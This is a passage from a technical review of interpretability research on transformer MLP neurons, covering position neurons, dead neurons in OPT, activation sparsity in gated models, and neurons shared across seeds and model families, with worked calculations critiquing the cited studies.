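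With the mask, $p$ tokens are available at position $p$. Suppose that an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) attends to them equally, so each gets a weight of $1/p$. If the text opens with a special marker that has the value 1 in some direction, and all other tokens have the value 0, the head's output in that direction is $1/p$, which is 1 at the first position, 0.1 at the tenth and 0.001 at the thousandth. An MLP neuron with an input weight of −1 on that direction and a bias of 0.01 has a pre-activation of $0.01 - 1/p$, so it is on at every position after 100.

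This would explain which neurons formed in the model without position embeddings. The signal $1/p$ only falls as $p$ grows, so it crosses any threshold once, and a neuron that depends on it can switch only once. To switch repeatedly, a neuron needs a signal that rises and falls. Position embeddings can provide one directly. Without them, the model would have to build it from several threshold neurons in an earlier layer. Voita and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but it fits their results.

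Models do learn position in this way or a similar one. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters without any position information. On the Pile, the largest reached a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for an equivalent model with learned position embeddings. (Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a value of 13 is like choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.) They then trained a probe on each layer to predict a token's position from 0 to 1,023. In the model without position embeddings, the probe did no better than chance at the first layer, but it could predict position better than chance within four layers. By the middle of the network, it was about as accurate as for the model with learned embeddings.

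The probe became less accurate further into the text. A signal like $1/p$ would have this effect, because it differs by 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 but by only a millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001.

Haviv and colleagues conjecture that causal attention lets the model estimate how many tokens come before the current one. To test this, they trained models that attend in both directions and fill in missing words. These models had a perplexity of 147 without position information and about 4 with it. They also shuffled the tokens before a chosen token in the causal language model, which raised the loss from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model depends on word order, but shuffling changes both the distances between tokens and their absolute positions, so the result doesn't show which matters.

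Later theoretical work supports part of the conjecture. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that, with suitable weights, the attention and MLP of the first layer are enough to recover absolute position. But Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* that the proof depends on the universal approximation theorem. That theorem guarantees that a large enough network can approximate a function, but the network may have to be impractically large, and training may not find the right weights. Haviv and colleagues' probe failed at the first layer, which suggests that real models take more than one layer to recover position.

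*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) is more sceptical, concluding that the causal mask merely favours early positions. In its experiments, models were trained on sequences in which the relevant information tended to be at the beginning or at the end. With a causal mask and no position encoding, they learned the bias towards the beginning but not the one towards the end, whereas a mechanism equivalent to position embeddings should have learned both. The disagreement with Haviv and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, because a signal that is sharp at the start of a text and almost flat at the end would let a probe estimate the approximate position of any token but would not help much to pick out the last few.

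Causal attention also makes neighbouring tokens' vectors similar, and this too depends on position. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, analyse a simple case in which a layer averages all earlier tokens equally and the tokens' vectors are unrelated. The outputs at position $i$ and at $d$ positions earlier then have a cosine similarity of about

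$$\sqrt{\frac{i-d+1}{i+1}}$$

where positions count from 0. For outputs ten tokens apart, this is 0.72 at position 20 but 0.995 at position 1,000, where the two averages share 99% of their terms. A model could use these similarities to tell positions apart near the start of a text, but the differences fade as the text gets longer. The calculation describes a network before training, when attention is roughly uniform, and a trained network may preserve more of the signal.

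### Position neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues applied the mutual-information test to their GPT-2 models and found similar neurons with a variety of patterns. These neurons are concentrated in layers 0 to 2, and some are universal. Gurnee and colleagues don't explain how they adapted a test for on/off neurons to GPT-2, whose neurons are almost never exactly off. They plot each neuron's average activation at every position along with its standard deviation, which shows how much the activation there still depends on the text.

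Position neurons are puzzling for the same reason unigram neurons are. Training could add a position neuron's output at position $p$ directly to the position embedding $\mathbf{P}_p$. Gurnee and colleagues note that the embedding would be more reliable, because it is identical in every text while a neuron's activation varies somewhat.

Position neurons are harder to explain than unigram neurons. Tied token embeddings may explain some unigram neurons, because their input and output roles could conflict, but GPT-2 uses position embeddings only on input. The embedding table also has a separate vector for every position, so it can represent any pattern across positions.

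As with unigram neurons, the model may use these neurons to add information after the first attention step because the same information in the embeddings would interfere with that step. Neurons may also be easier to train than position embeddings. To mark positions 1 to 300 in the embedding table, training has to change 300 separate vectors, while a neuron that is already on in that range can mark them all through one output vector. Both explanations are conjectures, but one could test the first by adding the average output of each early position neuron to the position embeddings and switching the neuron off. If the loss rose mainly because the first attention layer behaved differently, that would support the first explanation.

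### A challenge to the key-value view

Many researchers, following Geva and colleagues (2021, 2022), describe MLP layers as key-value memories. In this view, a neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output weights are a value that favours certain next tokens. The "weather" detector in OPT fits this description well.

Voita and colleagues argue that position neurons don't fit the view that MLP neurons match textual patterns to predictions. A strong position neuron is on or off regardless of the text, so it has no textual pattern as its key, and its output weights don't seem to favour any meaningful set of next tokens. Voita and colleagues conclude that MLP layers do more than match text to predictions and that the layers' role is still poorly understood.

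The argument about keys is convincing because the ten oscillatory neurons in OPT-125M are clear counterexamples to the claim that every key corresponds to a textual pattern. The argument about values is weaker because Voita and colleagues give no measurements for it. Comparing these neurons' output weights with the vocabulary would miss any effect they have through later layers, as it would for the token detectors.

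A broader version of the key-value view would still hold. Every MLP neuron compares the residual stream with its input weights and adds a multiple of its output weights, so one can always call these weights a key and a value. This includes position neurons, whose keys match the position embeddings in the residual stream. Position neurons refute only the more specific and more interesting claim that the keys are patterns in the text and the values are predictions.

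### Absolute position in models with rotary embeddings

OPT and GPT-2 have learned position embeddings, which few recent models use. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) is now much more common. Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens from two vectors, a query for the current token and a key for the earlier one. (These keys are unrelated to the keys of the key-value view.) RoPE rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its token's position. When the model takes the dot product of the two vectors, the rotations partly cancel, so the positions affect the score only through their difference.

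Models with RoPE nevertheless retain some information about absolute position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trace it to two sources. One is the step that turns scores into attention weights. If the score depends only on the distance between tokens, the weight that a token at position $i$ gives to one at position $j$ is

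$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{\sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)}}$$

where $f$ gives the score for each distance. The sum in the denominator has $i+1$ terms, so it depends on absolute position even though the numerator doesn't. If $e^{f(d)}$ halves with each step back, the denominator is 1 at position 0, 1.94 at position 4 and 1.998 at position 9. After that it hardly changes, so this source distinguishes only the first few positions.

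The other source is the first token. It can attend only to itself, so its vector in every layer depends only on which token it is. Many heads attend strongly to it and carry information from its vector to later positions. In Llama and Mistral models, the first token is normally a fixed marker, so this signal is the same for every text. Ruscio and colleagues replaced the marker's embedding with that of a random token in a version of Llama 3.2. This removed 40% of the absolute-position signal that they attribute to the residual stream at the first five positions.

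They measured the effect as the share of variation in attention that absolute position explains beyond what distance explains. The highest value for a single head was 0.05 in Llama, 0.11 in Qwen and 0.24 in Mistral. In all three models, the effect was largest at the first five positions and small after the first 25. Removing the causal mask from the trained models reduced the effect at the first five positions by 80% in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral.

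These percentages are only a rough guide to the relative importance of the two sources. Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that removing the mask also changes what the rest of the network computes. They also define their measure on the scores, which the model calculates before it divides by the sum, so the sum can affect the measure only indirectly, through its influence on later layers.

Models that read in both directions provide further evidence for the role of the mask. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) trained probes to predict position in small bidirectional models. The probes explained up to 99% of the variation in position in models with absolute position embeddings, compared with 6% to 32% in models with RoPE, depending on the layer.

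Other studies of RoPE describe features that are easy to confuse with position neurons but occur in attention heads and depend on relative distance. Barbero and colleagues found heads in Google's Gemma 7B that attend almost purely by distance, for example always to the previous token. These heads rely on the coordinates that RoPE rotates fastest, because a fast rotation makes the attention score drop sharply one token away from the target.

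Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, found that unusually large values in queries and keys tend to occur in pairs of coordinates that rotate too slowly to complete a full turn within the context. In one head of the small model Phi-1, such a pair shifts the scores for nearby tokens by roughly the same amount, which has no effect on attention, but lowers the scores for many distant tokens, which keeps the head from attending to some of them. The effect depends on the distance between two tokens, so it would be the same at positions 100 and 150 as at positions 1,100 and 1,150.

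No one seems to have published a count of position neurons in the MLP layers of a model with RoPE. Gurnee and colleagues studied Pythia-160M, which uses RoPE, but they show position neurons only for GPT-2. The results of Ruscio and colleagues suggest that any such neurons would mostly distinguish the first few tokens from the rest. Voita and colleagues' test would probably miss them, because a neuron that is on only at the first 10 of 2,048 positions scores below the cutoff. A fair search would divide the score by the neuron's entropy or use short texts. In texts of 100 tokens, the same neuron would score 0.33.

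Some newer models may contain even less information about absolute position. They alternate between layers that attend to the whole text without position encodings and layers that mix only nearby tokens or process the text recurrently. Kimi K3, a large open model released in 2026, has this kind of design. Dawes and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puvvada and colleagues in which probes recovered absolute position from models that attend to the whole text in every layer without position encodings, but not from models that alternate such layers with local ones. Dawes and colleagues found that the alternating models represent relative distance instead. Each local layer averages over a fixed window, so nearby tokens get similar vectors at position 5,000 as well as at position 500. If such models handle position this way, their MLP layers would have little absolute position to detect, and neurons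 like the ten in OPT-125M would be unlikely to form.

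## Dead neurons in OPT

Many neurons in OPT never activate on a large and varied collection of text. Voita and colleagues call these neurons dead. Some layers of the 66B model each have over 25,800 dead neurons, more than 70% of the layer.

For this count, the team used over 20 million tokens, about four times as many as for the token detectors. They added more encyclopedia text, mathematics and code, as well as European Parliament proceedings, legal texts, abstracts of medical papers, and Stack Exchange questions and answers.

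Nearly all the dead neurons are in the first half of the network. Larger models have more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fire less often. Within a model, the remaining neurons fire least often in the layers with the most dead neurons.

### How rare a trigger could be

A neuron that stayed silent might still respond to something the test text didn't contain. Suppose a neuron fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens and each token is an independent draw. The chance that it stays silent for $N$ tokens is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on the firing rate:

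$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

For 20 million tokens, the bound is about 1.5 in 10 million. OPT's training text contains roughly 180 billion tokens (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*), so a neuron at the bound would fire about 27,000 times in one pass through it. That may well be enough to train the neuron.

The true bound is looser because tokens aren't independent. A rare word often occurs many times in one document and nowhere else. If we treat the test text as 10,000 independent passages of 2,000 tokens, a neuron could respond to a topic that appears in one of every 3,300 passages and still have a 5% chance of looking dead.

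A detector for a very rare token could therefore be mistaken for a dead neuron, and so could one for a language missing from the test text. OPT's training text is mostly English, with a small amount in other languages. The parliamentary proceedings cover some European languages, but the test text might not have included any words that would activate a neuron for Thai.

Testing on more text would show how common such cases are. A neuron that fires on average once in 20 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in 20 million tokens, but less than a 1% chance of not firing in 100 million. As the text grows, the count of dead neurons should fall steeply if most of them are detectors for rare patterns, and level off if most are permanently inactive. Voita and colleagues report the count for only one amount of text.

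The paper considers the objection that the silent neurons might respond to very rare patterns. It replies that this wouldn't change its account, because it would be further evidence that the model assigns dedicated neurons to specific concepts.

### Few concepts and many neurons

Voita and colleagues propose that dead neurons result from the ratio of concepts to neurons. In their account, early layers mostly represent shallow features such as particular words, which are few enough for the model to give some of them their own neurons. This gets easier as the number of neurons grows. Later layers represent fine-grained meanings, which are too numerous for dedicated neurons, so the model spreads them over all its neurons. This would explain why dead neurons appear in early layers and why larger models have more of them.

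However, the account fits less well with the reply about rare patterns. If tens of thousands of silent neurons detect rare patterns, then early layers represent many concepts rather than a few. The account also becomes hard to refute if neurons that never fire and neurons that fire very rarely both count as evidence for it.

The idea that the model has run out of shallow concepts also has a problem. The token detectors in the 66B model cover about a fifth of the vocabulary, which leaves about 40,000 tokens without one, while a single layer can have over 25,000 idle neurons. Many of those tokens may be too rare to be worth a neuron, but the supply of short token sequences is practically unlimited, and recognizing them is useful. So something else probably also keeps the model from using its idle neurons.

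### Lost gradients

The shape of ReLU could be what keeps them idle. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight would change the loss. For a ReLU neuron with pre-activation $z$ and activation $a = \max(0, z)$, the gradients on one token are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\sigma'(z)\,\mathbf{x}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}} = a\,\mathbf{g}$$

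where $L$ is the loss and $\mathbf{g}$ is its gradient with respect to the MLP's output. If $z$ is negative, both $\sigma'(z)$ and $a$ are 0, so neither set of weights gets any gradient from that token. If $z$ is negative on every token, the neuron stops learning altogether. One unlucky update that makes the bias too negative could switch it off for the rest of training. It can recover only if the vectors it reads change, which is possible because the embeddings and earlier layers are still training.

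There is good evidence that ReLU's flat half hinders training. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) compared ReLU with SiLU, a smooth function much like GeLU, in models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The 3B model's loss on new text was 2.043 with ReLU and 1.974 with SiLU. They also trained a 3B model by applying one of the two functions at random to negative inputs, then switching fully to ReLU for the last 5% of training. Its loss was 1.992. This model and the one trained with ReLU throughout both use ReLU in the end, so the difference in loss must come from training. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from neurons that would otherwise have died.

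Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, followed neuron death directly. They trained a six-layer language model with 32,768 neurons per layer and recorded which neurons fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens:

| Layer | Neurons active on an average token | Neurons active somewhere in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 13.3% |
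| 1 | 6.8% | 79.3% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 73.0% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 86.1% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 95.6% |

As in OPT, the silent neurons are concentrated near the input. In the first layer, 97% of neurons fired in the first training batch, and 84% of the layer's neurons had stopped firing by the end. The text used for OPT was about 2,400 times larger than a batch, so silence in one batch is much weaker evidence that a neuron is dead. A neuron that fires once in 10,000 tokens on average would be silent in 44% of batches.

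To check whether the silent neurons mattered, Wild and Anderson took every neuron that was silent in the batch at step 50,000 of a million and held it at zero from then on. This removed about 30% of the model's neurons but made no statistically detectable difference to accuracy during the rest of training. When they removed the same share at random, performance collapsed. So most of the silent neurons had no further use, regardless of why they had gone silent.

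In another experiment, Wild and Anderson trained a model, counted the neurons each layer used, and trained a new model with only that many neurons in each layer. If early layers leave neurons unused because they have few concepts to represent, they should use nearly all of their neurons in the smaller model. But the first layer used only 1,364 of its 7,455 neurons (18%), compared with 7,455 of 32,768 (23%) in the original model. The other layers also left about the same share unused as before, although the smaller model performed substantially worse. This is strong evidence that a lack of concepts doesn't limit the number of neurons in use, at least in a model of this kind. They suggest that each layer can use only a certain fraction of its randomly initialized neurons.

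They also argue that neuron death isn't accidental, because few neurons switched off in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate (the size of each update) was highest, and many switched off soon afterwards. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if the learning rate declines over all million steps, it is still within about 1% of its peak at step 70,000, so most of the deaths also happened at nearly the highest rate. Their own comparison suggests that the learning rate matters. The first layer used 37% of its neurons at a peak rate of 0.001, 25% at 0.002 and 13% at 0.003, though it used 20% at 0.005. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) cites an earlier study that also linked how often neurons die to the learning rate.

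Learning rate alone can't explain the trend in OPT. Zhang and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.0006 for the 125M model and 0.00008 for the 66B model, yet the 66B model has more dead neurons. Width may matter more, since Wild and Anderson found in their experiments that a larger share of neurons went unused in wider layers. OPT's layers grow from 3,072 neurons in the 125M model to 36,864 in the 66B model.

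The two explanations are compatible. Training might push a neuron's pre-activation down because the neuron isn't useful at that moment, and ReLU could then keep it off even if it would have been useful later.

### Telling the explanations apart

Weight norms, which measure the overall size of a neuron's weights, could help identify neurons that stopped learning. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, and a neuron with no gradient has nothing to counteract it. In the usual version of the training method that OPT uses, each step multiplies a weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay setting, 0.1 for OPT. Over a whole run, a weight with no gradient shrinks by a factor of about

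$$e^{-\lambda\sum\eta}$$

where the sum is over all steps. With the published settings and a full schedule of 300 billion tokens, the exponent is about −20 for the 125M model and −0.66 for the 66B model. A neuron that died early would therefore have almost no weight left in the 125M model but about half its original weight in the 66B model. Weight norms should identify such neurons easily in the smallest model but much less clearly in the largest, where dead neurons are most common. A detector for a rare pattern, by contrast, would still receive some gradient and could keep larger weights.

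Weights can also show that a neuron can never fire. Layer normalization gives every MLP input a length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the model's width, before applying a learned scaling and offset. If we fold that scaling and offset into the neuron's weights and bias, its pre-activation can't exceed $\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\rVert\sqrt{d} + b_{\text{in}}$. If this bound is negative, no text can activate the neuron. If it is positive, some vector would activate the neuron, but there may be no text that produces such a vector.

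To look for rare triggers, researchers could run the model on every token in the vocabulary in several contexts, and on languages missing from the original test. Training checkpoints would show whether the neurons had fired earlier and when they stopped. These tests would distinguish rare detectors from permanently silent neurons, but they wouldn't show whether the silent ones could have been useful. To test that, researchers could give the dead neurons new random weights partway through training. If the neurons stayed active and the loss fell below that of an unchanged copy, the model had been limited by a lack of usable neurons, rather than a lack of concepts to represent.

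### The 350M exception

The 350M model has the same activation function (ReLU), tokenizer and training text as the other OPT models, but no dead neurons. Although it has position neurons, its neurons don't specialize in small sets of n-grams as the other models' do. So neither ReLU nor the text's statistics are enough to produce dead neurons. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) also found no dead neurons in T5, an encoder-decoder model from Google that uses ReLU. Only about 3% of its activations were nonzero on a given input, but every neuron activated on some input.

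Voita and colleagues point to the placement of layer normalization. If $F$ stands for an attention or MLP block, the usual OPT design and the 350M design update the residual stream as follows:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + F(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x})) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x} + F(\mathbf{x}))$$

*Quantizable Transformers* (2023) also notes that the released 350M model normalizes after attention. This normalization comes before the MLP, so the MLP reads a normalized vector in both designs. The designs differ in the residual stream, which the 350M model rescales after every block.

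This could make it harder for neurons to specialize in tokens. Suppose the vectors that the blocks add are all perpendicular to the embedding and to each other. In the usual design, if each vector is as long as the original embedding, the embedding's share of the stream's length after ten blocks is $1/\sqrt{11}$, or 30%. In the 350M design, if each vector is as long as its block's input, each rescaling divides that share by $\sqrt{2}$, which leaves only 3% after ten blocks. Neurons a few layers in would then receive a much weaker signal about the current token. But this is a conjecture, and it doesn't directly explain why no neurons are dead.

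The model also differs in the width of its word embeddings. Its configuration file, Hugging Face's *opt-350m / config.json*, lists 512 coordinates for them but 1,024 for the residual stream. According to the source code of vLLM, a program for running language models, a learned matrix expands each word embedding to the full width before the model adds the position embedding, which already has 1,024 coordinates. Information about words therefore starts out in at most half of the stream's dimensions, while information about position can use all of them. This could also explain why the model has position neurons but lacks the usual specialization in n-grams.

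The smaller embeddings seem a less likely cause than normalization. If the embeddings were random vectors with 512 coordinates, the closest of 50,000 other tokens would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.18 with a given token, so a neuron could still pick out one token easily. The 125M model follows the usual pattern, and its embeddings are only somewhat larger, with 768 coordinates. Two other differences probably matter even less. The 350M model has no separate normalization after the last layer, but its last block already ends with one. Its configuration file also lists a larger spread of initial weights, 0.02 instead of the 0.006 that Zhang and colleagues report, but 0.02 is the documented default for Hugging Face's *OPT* implementation and may not describe the training run.

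We can't determine the cause from one unusual model. Researchers could train four small models, one for each combination of normalization placement and word embedding width (full or half), and count the dead neurons in each.

### Activation sparsity in current models

Most recent models don't use ReLU, so the definition of a dead neuron doesn't carry over to them. A GeLU neuron whose pre-activation varies between −1.5 and −0.5 never has a positive activation, but its output still varies between about −0.10 and −0.17. Counting it as dead would ignore any information that variation carries.

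Gated models make the problem worse. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely used gated design in modern language models, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. The value of one hidden unit is

$$h_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}^j\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}^j\cdot\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the gate's dot product is −3, SiLU returns −0.14. If the other dot product is 10, the unit's value is −1.4, so a negative gate doesn't mean the unit is off. These units are also less likely to get stuck, because SiLU's slope at −3 is about −0.09, where ReLU's is 0. At −10, SiLU's slope is so close to 0 that learning could still be very slow.

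Researchers now usually measure how many activations a model can do without. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) keep the fewest values in a layer that make up a chosen share of its total absolute activation, and set the rest to zero. For example, if five units have values of 5, 3, −1, 0.5 and −0.5 and the share is 80%, the units with 5 and 3 stay and the other three become zero, giving a sparsity of 60%. A model's critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy.

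Szatkowski and colleagues tested Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5 models on nine tasks. Critical sparsity tended to be higher in larger models, and it was higher for the MLP's hidden units than for its inputs. It also depended heavily on the task. In LLaDA-8B, which generates text by repeatedly filling in masked tokens, critical sparsity for the hidden units ranged from 51% to 83% across tasks and averaged 68%. They report that this is substantially higher than in Llama models that generate text from left to right.

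They conclude that larger models have a longer tail of neurons that contribute little to performance. But their method chooses which units to set to zero separately for each token, so a unit that is dispensable on one token may be essential on the next. In the last layer of Wild and Anderson's model, only 3.0% of neurons were active on an average token, but 95.6% were active somewhere in the batch. A current model can therefore have high activation sparsity even if all its neurons are in use.

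No one seems to have published a count of units that stay inactive across a large corpus in a current gated model. One could test each unit by replacing its value with its average over the corpus and measuring the change in loss, since a unit that can be held constant everywhere carries no information the model needs. Such a count would need more text in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many separate MLPs. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Szatkowski and colleagues also studied, uses 8 of 128 experts per token, so an average expert would process only 1.25 million of 20 million tokens. The 95% bound on a silent unit's firing rate would then be 16 times as high as for OPT.

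## How far these neurons recur, and whether models depend on them

Gurnee and colleagues compared finished models, so their results don't show when universal neurons form during training. Correlations also can't show whether a model's predictions depend on these neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) examined both questions in GPT-2 small. A larger study from 2026 looked for matching neurons across different model families, which is a harder test than comparing models trained from different random seeds.

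### Universal neurons during training

Nandan and colleagues took Stanford's five GPT-2 small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of their 400,000 training steps. They recorded every neuron's activations on 5 million tokens from the Pile. They kept the threshold of 0.5 for excess correlation but applied it to two models at a time, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over four comparison models. The first version of the paper, from July 2025, has these percentages of universal neurons:

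| Training steps | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.4 | Threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.74% | 9.58% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 5.56% | 10.99% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 5.71% | 11.33% | 2.41% |

The 5.71% figure is higher than the 4.16% in the seed study, probably because the definitions differ. At 300,000 steps, about 5.6% of neurons score between 0.4 and 0.5, but only 3.3% score between 0.5 and 0.6. If scores vary between comparison models, more neurons will rise above 0.5 by chance than fall below it. Averaging over four models removes much of this variation.

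At the 0.5 threshold, the number of universal neurons rose from about 1,750 to about 2,100. About 85% of this growth came before step 200,000, although Nandan and colleagues describe it as steady. The first checkpoint already had 83% as many universal neurons as the last, so most formed in the first quarter of training. Finding out exactly when they formed would require earlier checkpoints.

More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, compared with the fewer than 6% expected if a new set were drawn at random each time. Persistence was above 90% in the last two of the model's twelve layers and lowest in layers 2 to 5. It was also fairly high in the earliest layers, where GPT-2's unigram and position neurons are most common.

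The membership of the set of universal neurons changes more than its size does. If exactly 80% of the universal neurons at step 100,000 were still universal at step 200,000, about 350 would have dropped out and 650 others would have joined. Many of the 350 may have changed little, because 58% of universal neurons score between 0.5 and 0.6.

It is also unclear whether universal neurons are more stable than others. A neuron stays in the same place in its model throughout training, so it keeps its counterpart in another model unless one of the two changes. Perhaps most neurons, universal or not, change little after the first 100,000 steps. Correlating each neuron's activations at step 100,000 with its activations at step 300,000 would show whether universal neurons change less.

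### Switching off universal neurons

Nandan and colleagues tested whether the model depends on its universal neurons by setting all their outputs to zero. The loss rose and the predicted probabilities changed substantially at all three checkpoints. When they zeroed the universal neurons one layer at a time, those in the first layer had by far the largest effect.

This is the closest thing to evidence that GPT-2 uses its unigram and position neurons, since both are common in the first layers. It also fits the earlier finding that later layers of GPT-2 small rely on what the first MLP adds to the embedding. But changing the first layer affects the input of every later layer, so first-layer neurons could have a larger effect without carrying more important information.

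For comparison, Nandan and colleagues ablated all the non-universal neurons, which are about 95% of the neurons in GPT-2 small, and report that the predictions changed very little. This result is hard to believe. Taken literally, it means that the model could run almost normally on about 2,000 of its 36,864 neurons.

Several earlier findings are evidence against that. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found that removing only the first MLP made GPT-2 small score the wrong name above the right one in their task. In Wild and Anderson's model, performance collapsed after they removed about 30% of neurons at random. The universal unigram neurons can extend the embeddings of only a small part of the vocabulary, so the first MLP must use other neurons for the remaining tokens.

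Zeroing neurons should make the result even less likely. Many GPT-2 neurons have a small negative activation most of the time, so zeroing them adds a constant vector to the residual stream. If 3,000 neurons in a layer have an average activation of −0.1, and their output vectors are equally long and perpendicular to one another, zeroing them all shifts the stream on every token as much as changing one such neuron's activation by about 5.5.

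One possible explanation is that the control group was smaller than the description implies. The methods section refers to "control (non-universal) neurons", while the results refer to all non-universal neurons. Nandan and colleagues don't say how many neurons they ablated or whether they matched the two groups. If the control group was a random sample of about 2,000 neurons, a small effect would be much less surprising.

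Even then, the groups would differ in more than universality. Universal neurons have larger weights than other neurons, and some have unusual functions. Gurnee and colleagues found some that deactivate attention heads and others that change how spread out the model's predictions are. A few of these could cause much of the damage when all the universal neurons are removed at once.

A fairer control would pair each universal neuron with a non-universal one from the same layer whose activations vary as much and whose output weights are as large. Holding each neuron at its own average activation would avoid the constant shift caused by setting it to zero.

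No one seems to have ablated unigram, alphabet or position neurons as separate groups, and Nandan and colleagues leave ablations of neuron families to future work. Such a test would have to measure the loss where the neurons act, because an average over all tokens could hide the effect. If a unigram neuron's word makes up one token in 10,000 and removing the neuron raises the loss after that word by 1, the average loss rises by only 0.0001.

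### Matching neurons across model families

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) compared Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 models, which differ in much more than their seeds. The models range from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and have about 40,000 to 2 million neurons each. Dravid and two other members of the team had introduced the term "Rosetta neurons" in a 2023 study of image models.

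The researchers ran each pair of models on the same set of about 10 million tokens from the Pile and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. Two neurons count as Rosetta neurons if each is the other's best match.

Different model families can split the same text into different tokens, so their activations don't line up token by token. Dravid and colleagues cut the text only where both tokenizers have a boundary. If one tokenizer has a single token for "weather" and another splits it into "we" and "ather", the word becomes one unit. They then compare the first model's activation on the whole word with the second model's average activation over the two pieces.

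The mutual rule treats near-duplicate neurons differently from the rule in the seed study. Suppose that two models each have $n$ near-identical "however" neurons, and that tiny random differences decide which pairs correlate best. A given pair is a mutual best match if its correlation is the highest of the $2n-1$ correlations that involve either neuron. There are $n^2$ pairs, so the expected number of matches is

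$$\frac{n^2}{2n-1}$$

With three neurons in each model, this is 1.8. All three would count as universal under the rule that Gurnee and colleagues used.

The mutual rule is more lenient in another respect, because it sets no minimum correlation and so could count pairs that match only by chance. By the same formula, if all the correlations between two models with 40,000 neurons each were independent random numbers, about 20,000 pairs would be mutual best matches.

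Dravid and colleagues therefore ran two controls. In one, they matched untrained networks with random weights and found very few pairs, with no trend by size. In the other, they matched trained models after shuffling one model's activations across text positions, which preserves how often and how strongly each neuron activates but not where in the text it does so. Only 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no systematic trend. The correlations are evidently far from independent, perhaps because a few neurons with unusual activations are the best match for many others.

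The controls are good evidence that Rosetta neurons reflect shared responses to the text, but they don't show that these responses are strong or specific. Two neurons that both activate slightly more on code than on prose could be each other's best match despite a low correlation, and shuffling would break up that pair too. Dravid and colleagues don't report the distribution of correlations among matched pairs. A comparison with random mixtures of neurons, as in the seed study, would show how much the matches depend on the neuron axes.

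### A growing number but a shrinking share

The number of Rosetta neurons rises with model size, but more slowly than the number of neurons. Dravid and colleagues fitted a power law,

$$R = cN^{\alpha}$$

where $R$ is the number of Rosetta neurons, $N$ is the average number of neurons in the matched models, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 in every comparison. When the number of neurons doubles, the number of Rosetta neurons therefore rises by about 41% to 62%, and their share of all neurons falls by about 19% to 29%. From 40,000 neurons to 2 million, the number would rise 7- to 15-fold, and the share would fall to between 14% and 31% of its original value.

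The fits are very close, with an $R^2$ of about 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. But some comparisons include only a few sizes:

| Families compared | Sizes compared | Largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia and OPT | 6 | 12B and 13B |
| OPT and Qwen2.5 | 5 | 30B and 32B |
| Pythia and GPT-2 | 3 | 1.4B and 1.5B |
| Pythia, OPT and GPT-2 | 3 | 1.4B, 1.3B and 1.5B |
| Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 | 4 | 12B, 13B and 14B |

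A power law has two adjustable constants, so it will fit almost any three steadily rising points well. Comparisons with more points are more convincing, and so is the similarity of the exponents. For the three-family comparisons, the team kept only the neurons in a shared model that had a match in both of the others. The number of these neurons still followed a power law under this stricter rule.

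They also relaxed the rule so that each neuron only had to be among the other's $k$ best matches. A larger $k$ produced more pairs, but the exponent stayed in a narrow range below 1. In a separate test, they matched Pythia-6.9B with OPT-6.7B using between 1,000 and 100 million tokens of text. The set of Rosetta neurons became more stable as the amount of text grew, and they chose 10 million tokens to balance stability against computation.

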